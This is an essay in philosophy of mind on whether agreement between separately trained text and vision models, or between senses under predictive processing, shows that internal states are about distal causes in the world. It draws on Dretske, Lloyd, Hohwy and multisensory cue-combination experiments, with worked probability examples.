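# Agreement between text and vision models as evidence that their states are about the world

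## What a predictive model's states are about, and how agreement might show it

Predictive models are systems that learn by predicting their own inputs. The language models behind chatbots learn to predict the next piece of a text. According to predictive processing, a theory of perception, the brain similarly predicts the signals coming from the senses, using a model of what causes them, and corrects itself when the predictions are wrong. Both kinds of system receive only signals, and philosophers and machine-learning researchers disagree about whether their internal states are about those signals or about the things in the world that produce them. One proposed test is whether systems with different inputs agree. If sight and hearing, or a model of images and a model of text, end up in matching states although their signals have little in common, the match may be evidence that the states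 are about a shared cause in the world.

Suppose a dog is barking behind a fence, and a passer-by's auditory system predicts the next sound. A language model given the words "The dog behind the fence began to" assigns a high probability to "bark". Each system uses an internal state to make its prediction. That state could be about the signal (a pattern of vibration, or the habits of English word order), about the dog, or about something that links the two, such as the sound in the air or the writer's idea of a dog.

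For language models, all of these answers have defenders. *Are language models rational?* (2024) gives an argument for the signal: the model's job is to capture the probabilities of the next word, so its states are right or wrong according to the data, not the world in which people produced it. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, lean towards the dog, arguing that the strings that go into a language model have natural histories that may be enough to connect the model's words to things. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion on the grounds that what people write depends so heavily on their surroundings that a capable predictor has to model those surroundings as well as the author. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives the intermediate answer, that language models mimic the compressed picture of the world that humans reason with,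 not the physical world.

### Content and the chain of causes

A state's content is what the state is about, and it determines what would make the state accurate or mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* uses the example of the belief that today is sunny. Whether that belief is true depends on the weather and on the belief's content, since a belief that today is hot would be true under different conditions. Asking what a predictive model's state is about therefore means asking what would make that state wrong.

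*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams 2025) gives a case that distinguishes between the rival answers. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news hardly spreads and nobody retrains the language model, which still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The model is now wrong if its task is to name capitals, but still right if its task is to give the likeliest next word, because most people also go on writing "Warsaw". It is also still right about what most people think, so the case does not separate the text from people's picture of the world. The phrase "raining cats and" does, because "dogs" is an excellent prediction of the text even though no writer thinks dogs are falling. Before the capital moved, the model was right on every reading, so successful prediction alone cannot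 show which reading is correct as long as the text matches the world.

Several causes stand between a dog and a brain state. The dog's coat reflects light, the light stimulates cells in the retina, and those cells stimulate others further in. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, traces the same sequence in the visual system of a toad. The proximal input is the signal that reaches the system, such as light at the retina or, for a computer model, pixels or text tokens. A distal cause is something further back that produces the signal, such as the dog. The distality problem is to explain why a state is about the distal cause and not about a nearer link in the chain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* raises it for hearing as well as sight. For hearing, the problem is to explain why the state means *dog* and not the sound of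 barking, the vibration of the eardrum or the motion of a small bone in the ear.

Every link in the chain is a cause of the state, so saying that a state is about whatever causes it doesn't single out one link. Each step also adds noise, so the state will carry more information about its near causes than about its far ones. A theory that picks the link about which the state carries the most information would therefore pick too near a cause. Kiefer (2014) raises this objection to such theories in *Chapter 8*, a commentary on Jakob Hohwy's book *The Predictive Mind*. Hohwy replied that a predicting system "triangulates" on a cause at one particular depth. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, also list picking the wrong link among the faults of recent informational theories.

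For text, the chain is longer and less reliable. Someone has to meet a dog, or hear of one, and then write about it, and people often write about dogs that are absent, imaginary or long dead. Williams notes that words often occur without the things they name, which is a serious obstacle to explaining the connection between word and dog by correlation alone.

The disjunction problem is a separate problem about error. Suppose a sheep in a dark field sets off the state that dogs normally set off. (Kiefer discusses the reverse, a dog taken for a sheep.) We would naturally say that the state means *dog* and is mistaken on this occasion, but we need a reason not to say that it means *dog-or-sheep-at-night* and is correct. Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, represent the distality and disjunction problems with two crossing lines. The horizontal line orders causes from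 distant to near, and the distality problem is about where on that line the content falls. The vertical line orders propositions from logically stronger to weaker, and the disjunction problem is about how broad or narrow the content is.

Agreement between channels (routes by which information reaches a system, such as sight or touch) bears mainly on distality, which is whether a state is about a thing in the world rather than the signals it produces in the senses. A second sense also catches some mistakes. If someone sees a sheep and takes it for a dog, hearing can correct them, because sheep don't bark. But foxes do bark, and a fox at dusk might both look and sound like a dog. Sight and hearing would then agree, but their agreement wouldn't settle whether the state they share means *dog* or *dog-or-fox*.

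### What prediction training produces

Language models are trained on tokens, which are words or parts of words. "Statistical relationship", in Williams's example, might split into "stat", "istical" and "relationship". The network receives a stretch of text with the continuation hidden and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the network's connections according to how far this output was from the actual next token, and the process is repeated over a huge body of text. This procedure never compares a sentence with the world, so it does not correct the model for predicting a false continuation when that is the likeliest one. Many chatbots are then trained further on human ratings of whole answers, and Williams thinks that this stage does select partly for meaning.

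Some vision models learn in much the same way, by filling in hidden patches of an image. A text-only model learns from text alone, a vision model from images or video alone, and a vision-language model from both text and visual data.

Theorists of predictive processing usually have in mind a generative model, which describes how hidden variables produce the inputs and derives its predictions from those variables. A model with a variable for "dog present" could predict a bark, a moving shape and the feel of fur from the same value of that variable. Part of the dispute is whether a text-only model contains anything like this or relies only on regularities among words. Its training objective does not settle the question, because either kind of model would predict most text well.

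Researchers can directly inspect a model's embedding of an input, which is the list of numbers the model uses to represent it. They treat the list as a point in a space with many dimensions, where similar inputs tend to lie close together. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* gives the example of a language model in which the point for "dog" is near those for "pet", "bark" and "furry" and far from the one for "molasses".

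The raw numbers of two models are not comparable, since the axes of one space have no counterpart in the other. Researchers compare similarities instead. For each model they fill in a table, called a kernel, with the similarity between every pair of items. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compute each entry as an inner product,

K(i, j) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩,

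where f(xᵢ) is the embedding of item i. To compare a vision model with a language model they fill one table from pictures and the other from the pictures' captions. If the dog picture is close to the wolf picture and far from the teapot, and the captions stand in the same relations, the tables match. The degree of match is the models' representational alignment, which has nothing to do with aligning AI with human values.

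### The test

The argument from agreement can now be set out in steps.

1. Two channels differ in their proximal inputs.
2. The states that the two channels produce agree.
3. A shared cause explains this agreement better than anything else does.
4. So the states are about that cause.

The retinal image lies only on the route from the dog to the eye, and the vibration of the eardrum only on the route to the ear. Traced backwards, the two routes first meet at the dog, so no link nearer than the dog can explain why both channels agree. This seems to be the kind of answer the distality problem needs, but it doesn't rule out causes farther back than the dog. The dog's parents are also a common cause of the sight and the sound, and so is whatever brought the dog to the fence. The argument needs to select the *nearest* common cause, and its premises as stated give no reason to prefer that one.

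Fred Dretske made a version of the argument in 1986, which Garson reconstructs in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*. In it, an organism can detect some object F in two ways. F can produce a retinal stimulus S1 or a sound stimulus S2, and either is enough to cause the same internal state R. R has as much claim to be about S1 as about S2, so choosing either would be arbitrary, and F seems to be the only choice that isn't. Dretske himself saw the objection that R might be about S1-or-S2, a disjunction of proximal stimuli. Having two channels doesn't rule this out, so a defender of the test needs some further reason to reject it.

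Premise 3 also needs empirical support. Agreement has other possible explanations, and how far one can dismiss them depends on what the systems learned from. According to a rough ranking in Quanta Magazine, two models trained on the same data may agree because both have picked up its quirks. This is less likely when the datasets differ, and less likely still when the data are of entirely different kinds, such as text and images. Phillip Isola, the senior author of *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, says the models align "because they're both shadows of the same world".

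But different kinds of data do not always arrive by separate routes. If someone wrote a caption while looking at a photograph of a dog, the pixels and the words both come from the photograph, so their nearest common cause is the photograph, not the dog. Huh and colleagues allow for this, since in their scheme a text can derive from an image of the world as well as from the world. Alexei Efros, a critic of the hypothesis, objects that the pictures and captions in their comparison contained very similar information by design. Premise 1 therefore needs to be strengthened to require that the routes stay separate all the way back to the cause that the states are supposed to be about.

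Even if premises 1 to 3 are true, they establish only that the agreement has some cause. Concluding what the states are *about* requires a further principle connecting content to the explanation of agreement. That principle is a substantial philosophical claim, and measurements of similarity do not supply it. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) make this objection to strong readings of the evidence from AI models. They argue that kernel comparisons can show that two systems organise information alike, but provide no criterion for what fixes the content of either.

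### Agreement inside one system and between two

In Dretske's organism, both routes end in a single state, which then guides what the animal does. The convergence is part of how the animal works, so something in the animal would go differently if the eye and the ear disagreed.

This is not true of a text-only model and a vision model that different teams trained separately. Neither has received a signal from the other. A researcher chooses and pairs the pictures and captions, runs both models and compares the tables, which has no effect on either model. Claims about convergence between AI models, including the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (roughly, that models trained on different data are approaching a shared statistical model of reality), rest largely on this external kind of agreement. Much of the newest evidence does too. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*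 (2026), for example, extends the comparison from how language and vision models arrange their data to how their internal states affect their outputs.

It is not obvious whether agreement between separately trained models is better evidence than agreement within a single model. Training one model on images and text together may push the two sides to match, and agreement produced that way is weaker evidence that the model's states are about the world. But a single system can use its agreement, for instance by revising what it sees in light of what it hears, and on many theories the way a system uses its states matters to their content. Some philosophers doubt that a second channel is important at all. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that training on several kinds of data is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system's states to refer to things.

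### Evidence of content and the making of content

If two witnesses independently give matching descriptions of a burglar, the police have good reason to think that there was a burglar and that both statements are about the same person. But the agreement doesn't make either statement about the burglar, since each would have been about the burglar even if there had been no other witness.

Roche and Sober draw this distinction for content in general. They separate the question of what *makes* a neural state about a fly rather than a pattern on the frog's retina from the question of what would be *evidence* that it is about the fly, and they pursue only the second. They use the Akaike Information Criterion, a statistical tool that scores a hypothesis by the logarithm of the probability it gives the data, minus its number of adjustable parameters. In their invented example, the hypothesis that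 flies cause the state gives the data a probability of 1/10 and has one parameter, so it scores about −3.3. The hypothesis that ten separate retinal patterns cause it fits the data much better, with a probability of 9/10, but it has ten parameters and scores about −10.1. The fly hypothesis therefore has the higher expected predictive accuracy.

However, to turn this into a result about meaning, Roche and Sober have to assume that a state means whatever raises the probability of its occurring, and they say they do not claim this is an adequate theory. Using agreement as evidence of what states are about also requires a theory that links a state's causes to its content, and that theory needs independent support.

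One could instead hold that agreement is part of what gives a state its content. This is a serious option for a single system, and Dretske's argument is naturally read as saying that R is about F partly because the system has two routes to F. It is much harder to believe for two separate models. It would mean that a language model's states are about dogs partly because a vision model exists on another computer, and that deleting the vision model would make those states less about dogs, or not about dogs at all. A defender could weaken the claim and say that each model's own structure, in its relation to the world, fixes the content, and that comparing the models only reveals this structure. That view is more plausible, but it makes agreement evidence of a state's content rather than part of its source.

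## How predictive processing gets from sensory signals to outside causes

Predictive processing describes how a single system with several senses could infer the causes of its signals, and why it should infer one cause rather than two when two senses agree.

### Reducing error step by step

Wiese, in *What are the contents of representations in predictive processing?*, starts from a simplified equation for how the world produces a signal:

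s = g(c) + ω.

Here s is the sensory signal, c stands for the hidden causes, g is the function that turns causes into signals, and ω is noise. The brain receives only s, so it has to estimate both c and g. It uses its current estimate of c to predict the signal as g(c). It subtracts this prediction from the actual signal to get the prediction error, shifts its estimate of c in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeats. More slowly, it also adjusts g, learning how causes of that kind produce signals. The brain weights each error in proportion to the signal's precision, which is one divided by the variance of the noise. A noisy signal produces large errors even when the estimate is right, so an error in one should change the estimate only a little.

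Suppose someone reaches for a cup in dim light. Sight puts the cup 10 cm from the edge of the table, with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical error) of 1 cm. Touch puts it at 12 cm, with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The model has one variable for the cup's position and predicts both signals from it. If the estimate starts at 10 cm, the prediction is exact for sight and off by 2 cm for touch. Each error is weighted by its signal's precision, which is 1 for sight and 1/4 for touch, so the touch error pushes the estimate up with a strength of 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. As the estimate rises, the sight error grows and pushes it back down. The estimate settles at 10.4 cm, where the downward push from sight (0.4 × 1) and the upward push from touch (1.6 × 0.25) both equal 0.4.

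Predictive processing stacks many of these loops. As Facchin explains in *Are generative models structural representations?*, each level predicts the activity of the level below, and only the bottom level predicts sensory input. Predictions travel down and errors travel up until the errors across the whole hierarchy are as small as the system can make them. Lower levels predict fast, detailed changes, such as which receptors will fire next. A high level might predict how a friend's temperament will change after the birth of a first child, an example from Pain and Mann's *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* (2024).

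The system settles into a state that corresponds roughly to the most probable causes of the signal, given the model, so theorists call the process approximate Bayesian inference, after Bayes' rule for updating probabilities on evidence. Wiese points out that the brain can do this without representing any probabilities. In the cup example, the system needs only two signals, two precisions and a running estimate.

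The system can also reduce error by acting. Pain and Mann describe someone who wakes at night and sees a sinister figure in the corner. The hypothesis that a figure is there explains the dim visual signal well, but it also predicts what the corner will look like with the light on. The person turns on the light, the prediction fails, and a new hypothesis (clothes on a chair) replaces the old one.

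### Combining two senses

The point where the two errors cancel has a simple formula. If x₁ and x₂ are the two signals, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the combined estimate is

ŝ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where w₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²) and w₂ = 1 − w₁.

For the cup, sight gets a weight of 0.8 and touch 0.2, so the combined estimate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.4. Its variance is σ₁²σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²) = 0.8, lower than the variance of either sense alone.

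Ernst and Banks (2002) tested whether people combine sight and touch in this way. Four people judged the height of a horizontal bar about 55 mm tall, which they saw in a 3D display, felt between finger and thumb, or both saw and felt. The experimenters blurred the visual bar by shifting its dots, at four levels of noise. They first measured each sense separately. By touch, people could reliably detect a difference of about 8.5% of the bar's height. By sight, the figure rose from 4% without noise to 20% at the highest level. From these thresholds, the formula predicts that the weight on sight falls from about 0.82 to 0.15 as the noise increases.

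In the main experiment, people saw and felt a bar whose seen and felt heights differed by up to 6 mm. They compared it with a bar whose seen and felt heights were the same. The height at which the two bars seemed equal showed how much weight people gave each sense. These weights were close to the ones the formula predicts. People could also detect smaller differences with both senses than with either alone, by about the predicted amount. None of the four participants noticed that the seen and felt heights sometimes conflicted.

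The noise level changed randomly from trial to trial and each bar lasted one second, so the weights must have adjusted within that second. But the formula always combines the signals, however far apart they are. If sight puts a cup at 10 and touch puts a cup at 40, the formula gives one cup at 16, when the right conclusion is that there are two cups. Ernst and Banks kept their conflicts below 11% of the bar's height and noted that people might discount one sense if the gap were larger.

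### One cause or two

A model with separate variables for the cup we see and the cup we feel could set them to 10 and 12 and match both signals exactly, whereas a model with one variable leaves errors of 0.4 and 1.6. If only the fit to the present signals mattered, two variables would always be better than one.

The model with two variables allows for a cup seen at 10 and another felt at 30, and for countless other combinations, so it gives each of them a low probability. The model with one variable puts most of its probability on signals that nearly agree, so it predicts them better when they do. One can also measure this advantage in bits. Suppose that positions on the table vary with a standard deviation of 10 cm. If a single cup produces both signals, a model with one shared variable can encode each pair of signals in about 2.2 fewer bits, on average, than a model that treats them as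 unrelated.

Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, turned this comparison into a model of perception. Let C = 1 mean that the two signals have one cause, C = 2 that they have separate causes, and p that one cause is the case before any signal arrives. Bayes' rule gives

p(C=1 | x₁, x₂) = p(x₁, x₂ | C=1) p / [p(x₁, x₂ | C=1) p + p(x₁, x₂ | C=2) (1 − p)].

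The simplest calculation for the cup uses only the gap between the signals. With one cause, the gap comes from noise alone and has a variance of 1² + 2² = 5. With two causes, the two positions also vary independently, which adds 2 × 10² and gives 205. A gap of 2 cm has a probability density of about 0.120 with one cause and 0.028 with two, so with even prior odds, the probability of one cause is about 0.81. A gap of 8 cm would be very unlikely with one cause, and the probability of one cause falls to about 0.01.

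These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If positions varied with a standard deviation of only 1 cm, two separate cups would usually be close together anyway, and the same gap of 2 cm would give a probability of just 0.51. Agreement, including agreement between text and vision models, is therefore good evidence of a common cause only if separate causes would probably have produced disagreement.

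The final estimate is the average of the estimates under the two possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. With a gap of 2 cm, the best estimate of the position of the cup that the hand feels is 0.81 × 10.4 + 0.19 × 12, or about 10.7 cm (ignoring the small effect of the prior on position). If the touch signal had indicated 18 cm, the estimate would be about 17.9 cm, almost the same as from touch alone.

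Körding and colleagues presented nineteen people with a brief flash and a brief sound, each at one of five positions between 10° left and 10° right of centre. The participants pressed buttons to report where each had been. The model had four adjustable numbers: the noise in sight, the noise in hearing, the spread of positions that people expected, and the prior probability of a common cause. It explained 97% of the variance in the responses, compared with 56% for a model that always fuses the signals. To check whether the model was fitting random variation in the data, the researchers also fitted the numbers to half of the data and tested them on the other half, where the model still explained 96%.

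The fitted prior probability of a common cause was only 0.28, so people did not assume that a simultaneous flash and sound belonged together. Körding and colleagues also applied the model to an earlier experiment in which people said whether they perceived one cause or two, and it explained 72% of the variance in those answers. It also accounted for the odd result that, when people perceived two causes, they placed the sound farther from the flash than it really was. This is a selection effect, because people report two causes mostly on trials where sensory noise happens to have pushed the heard position away from the flash.

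Later work supports this picture. According to a 2026 review, *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, people shift gradually from combining the signals to separating them as the gap between them grows, which models that always combine them cannot explain. This is strong evidence that people weigh agreement much as they should according to the theory. It is weaker evidence about what their internal states represent, because the experimenters themselves defined the model's variable as the location of a flash or a noise, and then found that behaviour fits a model with such a variable.

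### Hohwy's theory and the depth problem

In chapter 8 of *The Predictive Mind*, Hohwy offers an account of why the variable is about the location. Kiefer summarises and criticises this account, which combines two older ideas. According to causal theories, a state is about something because of a causal relation between them, while according to descriptive theories it is about whatever fits the description the mind has built up. On Hohwy's view, the hierarchy builds a detailed description of a cause, and incoming signals keep correcting that description.

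For the causal part, Hohwy draws on theories by Chris Eliasmith and Marius Usher that use mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Roughly, a state is about whatever it shares the most mutual information with, on average, across all conditions. If a dog in a dark field triggers the state that usually goes with sheep, the state is still about sheep, so it is mistaken. Hohwy connects such mistakes to prediction error. Taking the dog for a sheep reduces the error at that moment but increases it over the long run, for instance by creating false expectations about where the sheep are.

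Kiefer replies that some mistakes never cause any further error. A walker might mistake a dog for a sheep and never think of it again. Kiefer suggests that a misperception is a perception that raises the risk of later error, even if none occurs. Hohwy finds this tempting but says that making the distinction between short-term and long-term error precise will take much more work.

The depth problem is more serious. A state carries more information about its near causes than about its far ones, and the nearest causes of most states in the hierarchy are other brain states. Eliasmith tried to solve this by excluding any dependence that computation inside the system fully explains. Kiefer thinks this excludes too much, because a system could then never directly represent its own states. Predictive processing makes the problem worse, since each level predicts the activity of the level beneath it,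 so most levels may seem to represent other parts of the brain. Dolega argues similarly in *Moderate Predictive Processing* that the theory lacks clear conditions for distinguishing a model of the world from a model of the system's own lower levels.

Hohwy accepts that internal states are tightly linked to the senses, but replies that one has to look at the hierarchy as a whole. Signals at the retina change rapidly as the eyes move and the light changes. A variable at a deep level can stay steady through those changes, and so may track a hidden cause better than any passing sensory state. The model "triangulates" on a cause at a particular depth because modelling a shallower or deeper one would lead to more error over time.

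The claim about tracking is partly right, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that three independent senses each report the position of an object with a standard deviation of 2, that positions vary with a standard deviation of 10, and that the system averages the three reports. The average shares about 3.1 bits of information with the object's true position and only about 2.6 bits with any single report. So a state can carry more information about a distal cause than about each of the proximal signals. But it can never carry more about the cause than about all the signals taken together, because it gets everything it has from them. An opponent can still say that the state is about the whole set of signals, which is close to the objection about disjunctions that Dretske raised. (Theories such as Dretske's and Dan Lloyd's, which use several channels to fix content, try to answer it in other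 ways.)

Hohwy's claim about error is more promising, and it helps with the gap noted earlier in the argument from agreement, which gave no reason to prefer the nearest common cause. In the dog example, a variable for the pattern on the retina predicts the next image quite well but does little to predict the bark. A variable for the dog's parents might help predict its size and coat, but not whether it is barking now. A variable for the dog itself predicts both the image and the bark, and once its value is known, facts about the parents add nothing to the prediction. The nearest common cause is therefore the most useful one to model.

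This shows which variable a good predictor should have. To conclude that the variable is *about* the dog, one must also assume that a state is about whatever plays the corresponding role in the world. Hohwy recognises this and says the reply works only if one stresses the theory's descriptive side over its causal side.

### Resemblance between the model and the world

Paweł Gładziejewski has developed that descriptive side into a theory of representation. He compares representations to maps. A map can show that a gulf is north of an island by placing one mark above another. The marks look nothing like water or land, but the relations between them match the relations between the places. In Facchin's summary, Gładziejewski counts an internal structure as a representation if it resembles its target in this way, guides action towards the target, can do so when the target is absent, and allows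 the system to detect its own errors. The last three conditions are needed because any structure resembles a great many things.

A generative model resembles the world in its pattern of causes and probabilities. Pain and Mann illustrate this with a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. In the rat's model, the variable for the lever is linked to predictions of how the lever looks, just as the real lever is linked to the light that reaches the rat's eye. The lever variable is also linked to the variable for food, just as pressing the real lever is linked to the arrival of food. On Gładziejewski's account, the model should also match how common such objects are in the rat's environment.

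Theorists draw a generative model as a graph, with a node for each variable and arrows showing how the variables influence one another. Facchin objects that although this graph resembles its target, it is a mathematical object, and the argument needs the physical structure in the brain to resemble the world. Artificial neural networks don't help the argument much, because each connection typically helps to store many different things and so doesn't correspond to a single item in the world. This is a good objection to looking for the map in the connections, but it applies less directly to comparisons of kernels, which use patterns of activity.

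Wiese raises a different difficulty, using a distinction from the philosopher Frances Egan. When a shop's cash register adds 1 and 1 to get 2, its states have *mathematical* contents, which are the numbers. They also have *cognitive* contents, which might be the price of an apple, the price of a pear and the total. The same sum could have been about other goods. In the cup example, the mathematical content of the final state is 10.4, and the formula for combining signals doesn't determine whether this is the position of a cup or the height of a bar.

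Egan holds that cognitive contents depend partly on what we want to explain. Wiese stays neutral on this but argues that the mathematics always limits which cognitive contents make sense, and does so more strictly as the model becomes more complex. Adding touch to a model of sight, for example, narrows the options because an interpretation must then make sense of both sets of predictions. Wiese adds that most current predictive processing models are too general to determine a single interpretation. Their basic structure also appears in Rick Grush's older theory, in which the brain simulates the body to predict its feedback.

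Kiefer and Hohwy have since proposed a joint theory that relies on both resemblance and role. On their view, a variable gets its content from its place in the whole network of predictions, and the network as a whole represents the world by sharing its causal structure. They also offer a measure of misrepresentation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

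KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(h) log [q(h) / p(h | e)].

Here q(h) is the probability the system gives to hypothesis h after approximate inference, and p(h | e) is the probability h should have given the evidence e, according to the system's generative model. If the system gives "sheep" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, when its model and the evidence support 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.33 bits. The divergence is zero if the two distributions match.

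Kirchhoff and Robertson (2018), in *Enactivism and predictive processing*, reply that this divergence measures information, not content. They argue that it reduces to covariance, meaning that two things vary together. Covariance is not enough for content. The number of rings in a tree varies with its age, but most people would not say that the tree has a state that could be mistaken about its age.

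This seems right about the formula. The calculation above would give 0.33 bits even if "sheep" and "dog" were replaced with other labels. The measure also compares two things inside the system, so it can be zero when the generative model is badly wrong about sheep. Kiefer and Hohwy accept the second point and propose a further comparison between the generative model and the actual causes. They can answer the first point by saying that structure and role supply the content, and that the divergence only measures error once the content is in place. But then structure and role alone must determine what a state refers to, and whether structure can do this is itself a hard question.

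### Whether a useful hidden variable must be a real cause

Theorists of predictive processing often call the hidden variables "causes", which can make the step from prediction to the outside world look smaller than it is. Mathematically, a hidden variable is whatever helps to generate the right probabilities for the inputs. A ring's centre of mass, for example, is very useful for predicting how the ring will move and how it will feel in the hand. But it lies in the hole, where nothing pushes on the fingers or reflects light. The variable summarises the effects of many bits of metal and is not an additional cause.

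Two models can also predict equally well with different variables. Suppose one model predicts images of animals from an animal's size and distance, which vary independently and are rescaled to have the same bell-shaped distribution. A second model uses the sum and difference of these two numbers, each divided by √2. These new variables are also independent and have the same distribution, and the second model can recover size and distance from them when it generates its predictions. Both models therefore give every image exactly the same probability, so reducing prediction error on single images cannot favour size and distance over their sum and difference.

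There may be practical reasons to prefer one set. When an animal walks away, its distance changes but its size stays the same. The first model then has to update one variable, while the second has to update both. A system that predicts change over time and prefers simple changes therefore has some reason to keep size and distance apart. It has a stronger reason if it can act, because walking towards the animal changes only the distance. This supports Hohwy's emphasis on the long run, but it relies on time, action and a preference for simplicity as well as on prediction.

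An internal model can also be useful without being accurate. In *Predictive Processing and the Representation Wars*, Daniel Williams (2017) argues that, on the best reading of predictive processing, internal models serve practical success rather than faithful description, and their contents depend on the organism's own body and interests. An animal might do well with one variable for everything safe to eat, even though those things share no single substance.

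In the experiment by Ernst and Banks, a variable for the height of a bar was useful even though no bar caused the signals. People saw dots on a screen, reflected in a mirror, and felt forces from two motorised devices attached to the finger and thumb. The nearest common cause of what they saw and felt was the computer that controlled both. On many trials, a single number in the program set both the seen and felt heights, so the variable could be said to correspond to that number. On trials when the two heights conflicted, the program used two numbers, but people still combined the signals.

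Intervening would have shown that the sight and feel of the bar had separate causes. If someone had switched off the screen and left the motors running, the visible bar would have vanished, even in good light, while people could still feel it. With enough experiences like that, a model with separate variables for the seen bar and the felt bar would predict better. But the people in the experiment had only one second with each bar and couldn't interfere with the equipment, so a model with a single solid bar would have predicted almost everything they saw and felt.

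## Philosophical theories that use several channels to fix content

Hohwy's triangulation explains why a good predictor would have a variable that corresponds to a dog, but not why the variable is about the dog. Fred Dretske, Dan Lloyd and Peter Schulte looked for the answer in how a system's channels are arranged. Each proposed a version of the idea that a state is about something outside the body because many different signals can lead the system to that one thing.

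### Creatures that can learn new cues

Dretske's 1986 proposal defines representation in terms of the functions of internal states. A state *indicates* a condition if, in suitable circumstances, it occurs only when the condition holds. It *represents* the condition if indicating it is the state's function, meaning that natural selection or learning kept the state because it indicated that condition. The theory allows for error because a state can occur when the thing it has the function of indicating is absent, just as a heart can fail to pump blood even though pumping is its function.

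Dretske saw that functions alone don't solve the distality problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example of marine bacteria that need water with little oxygen. Tiny magnets inside the bacteria respond to magnetic north, which takes them down to the oxygen-poor sediment. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them up to their death instead. This is a misrepresentation if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-poor water, but if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they are working correctly even though the bacteria die. Natural selection doesn't settle which function they have, because the magnets led earlier bacteria to the sediment *by* tracking the field.

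If the bacteria had a second route, such as light sensors, Dretske's objection about disjunctions would return, because their internal state might then have the function of indicating "magnetic north or dim light".

Dretske's answer was to require that the creature be able to learn new cues. Garson illustrates this with a kangaroo rat that can detect rattlesnakes by sight or sound, either of which triggers the same internal state, R. Suppose the rat then learns what snakes smell like, and the smell alone comes to trigger R. Before this, one could have said that R meant "snake-shaped image or rattling sound". That list now leaves out the smell, and any new list will become incomplete when the rat learns another cue. Since no fixed list of stimuli fits R throughout the rat's life but the snake does, Dretske argued that if R has a single meaning that stays the same over time, R is about the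 snake.

Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so the list of stimuli that ever come to trigger R is finite. He considered whether Dretske could appeal to cues that the animal *might* have learned, but was unsure whether this would work. Garson's better answer is that content should follow function. Different rats learn different cues, so the species' mechanism has the function of producing R in response to whatever stimuli learning recruits, rather than to one rat's list.

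That description suggests a new proximal candidate: R could mean "one of the stimuli that I have learned to respond to is present". This content doesn't involve snakes, and it stays the same however many cues the rat learns. A defender of Dretske can reply that R could then never be mistaken because of bad learning. If the rat learned to respond to rustling grass, R would be correct whenever grass rustled, even though the rat kept running away from nothing. This reply seems good, but it relies on what R is for, so R's function now explains much of what Dretske used learning to explain. In *Naturalizing Semantics*, Slater also argues that Dretske's appeal to learning and unchanging meaning fails to show how misrepresentation is possible.

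The requirement also seems too strict, because it would mean that states from innate sensory systems can't misrepresent anything. By 1988 Dretske appears to have dropped the requirement as a general condition on content, keeping it only for the kind of content that explains behaviour. But then he again needed to explain how innate perception can be about distant things.

### Lloyd's two-detector creature

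For Dretske's purposes, either channel can trigger the state alone. Lloyd, in his book *Simple Minds* (1989), required the channels to act together, which is closer to a test of agreement. Aizawa (1994), in *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation*, sets out three conditions that Lloyd considered sufficient for a state to represent something:

1. **Multiple channels.** The state occurs only when at least two incoming signals occur together.
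2. **Convergence.** There is some single event on which all of these signals depend. If several events qualify, the state represents the one that is most probable given that the state has occurred.
3. **Uptake.** The state can cause behaviour or another representation.

Lloyd illustrates them with an imaginary creature called Squint, which lives on a flat plane and has to move towards light to survive. Squint has two light detectors whose fields of view overlap in one region. Each detector sends a signal to a device that switches on Squint's motor only if both signals arrive at once. The detectors sometimes fire in the dark, but they do so independently, so they rarely fire together.

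An invented example shows how much the second detector helps. Suppose a lamp shines in the overlap a tenth of the time, both detectors always respond to it, and in the dark each misfires independently one time in twenty. With only one detector connected, the probability that a lamp is shining when the detector fires is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 69%. With both connected, the probability when they fire together is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0025), or about 98%.

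Two lamps outside the overlap, each visible to only one detector, would also start the motor. Lloyd counts this as a mistake. He allows a state to represent only "natural" events, which we think of as wholes, and two unconnected lamps are not a natural event. (His example of an unnatural event is giving birth and withdrawing $10,000 from a bank.) This restriction also rules out the content "this stimulus or that one", although by stipulation. Lloyd adds that a single lamp in the overlap is usually more probable than two lamps in the right places.

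Aizawa objects that, under Lloyd's theory, a state still represents too near a cause. Light from the lamp must travel to the detectors before it can trigger them. Aizawa therefore argues that, given Squint's state, light on its way to both detectors is more probable than a lamp in the overlap. This light is also a single natural event by Lloyd's standards.

Aizawa's claim about the probabilities isn't quite right, because light from a lamp in the overlap can't exist without the lamp. With perfect detectors the two would be equally probable, and Lloyd says that a tie makes the state ambiguous. The lamp is more probable only if something sometimes goes wrong. Suppose fog hides the lamp a tenth of the time. Occasionally, both detectors will misfire while the lamp is on but hidden. With the numbers above, the lamp then has a probability of 97.56% given the state, and light in transit has 97.53%.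 If we describe the nearer event simply as light on that path, mirrors could make it more probable than the lamp. So what Squint represents would depend on how often it meets fog and mirrors, and better detectors could make its states more ambiguous, which is still a problem for Lloyd's theory.

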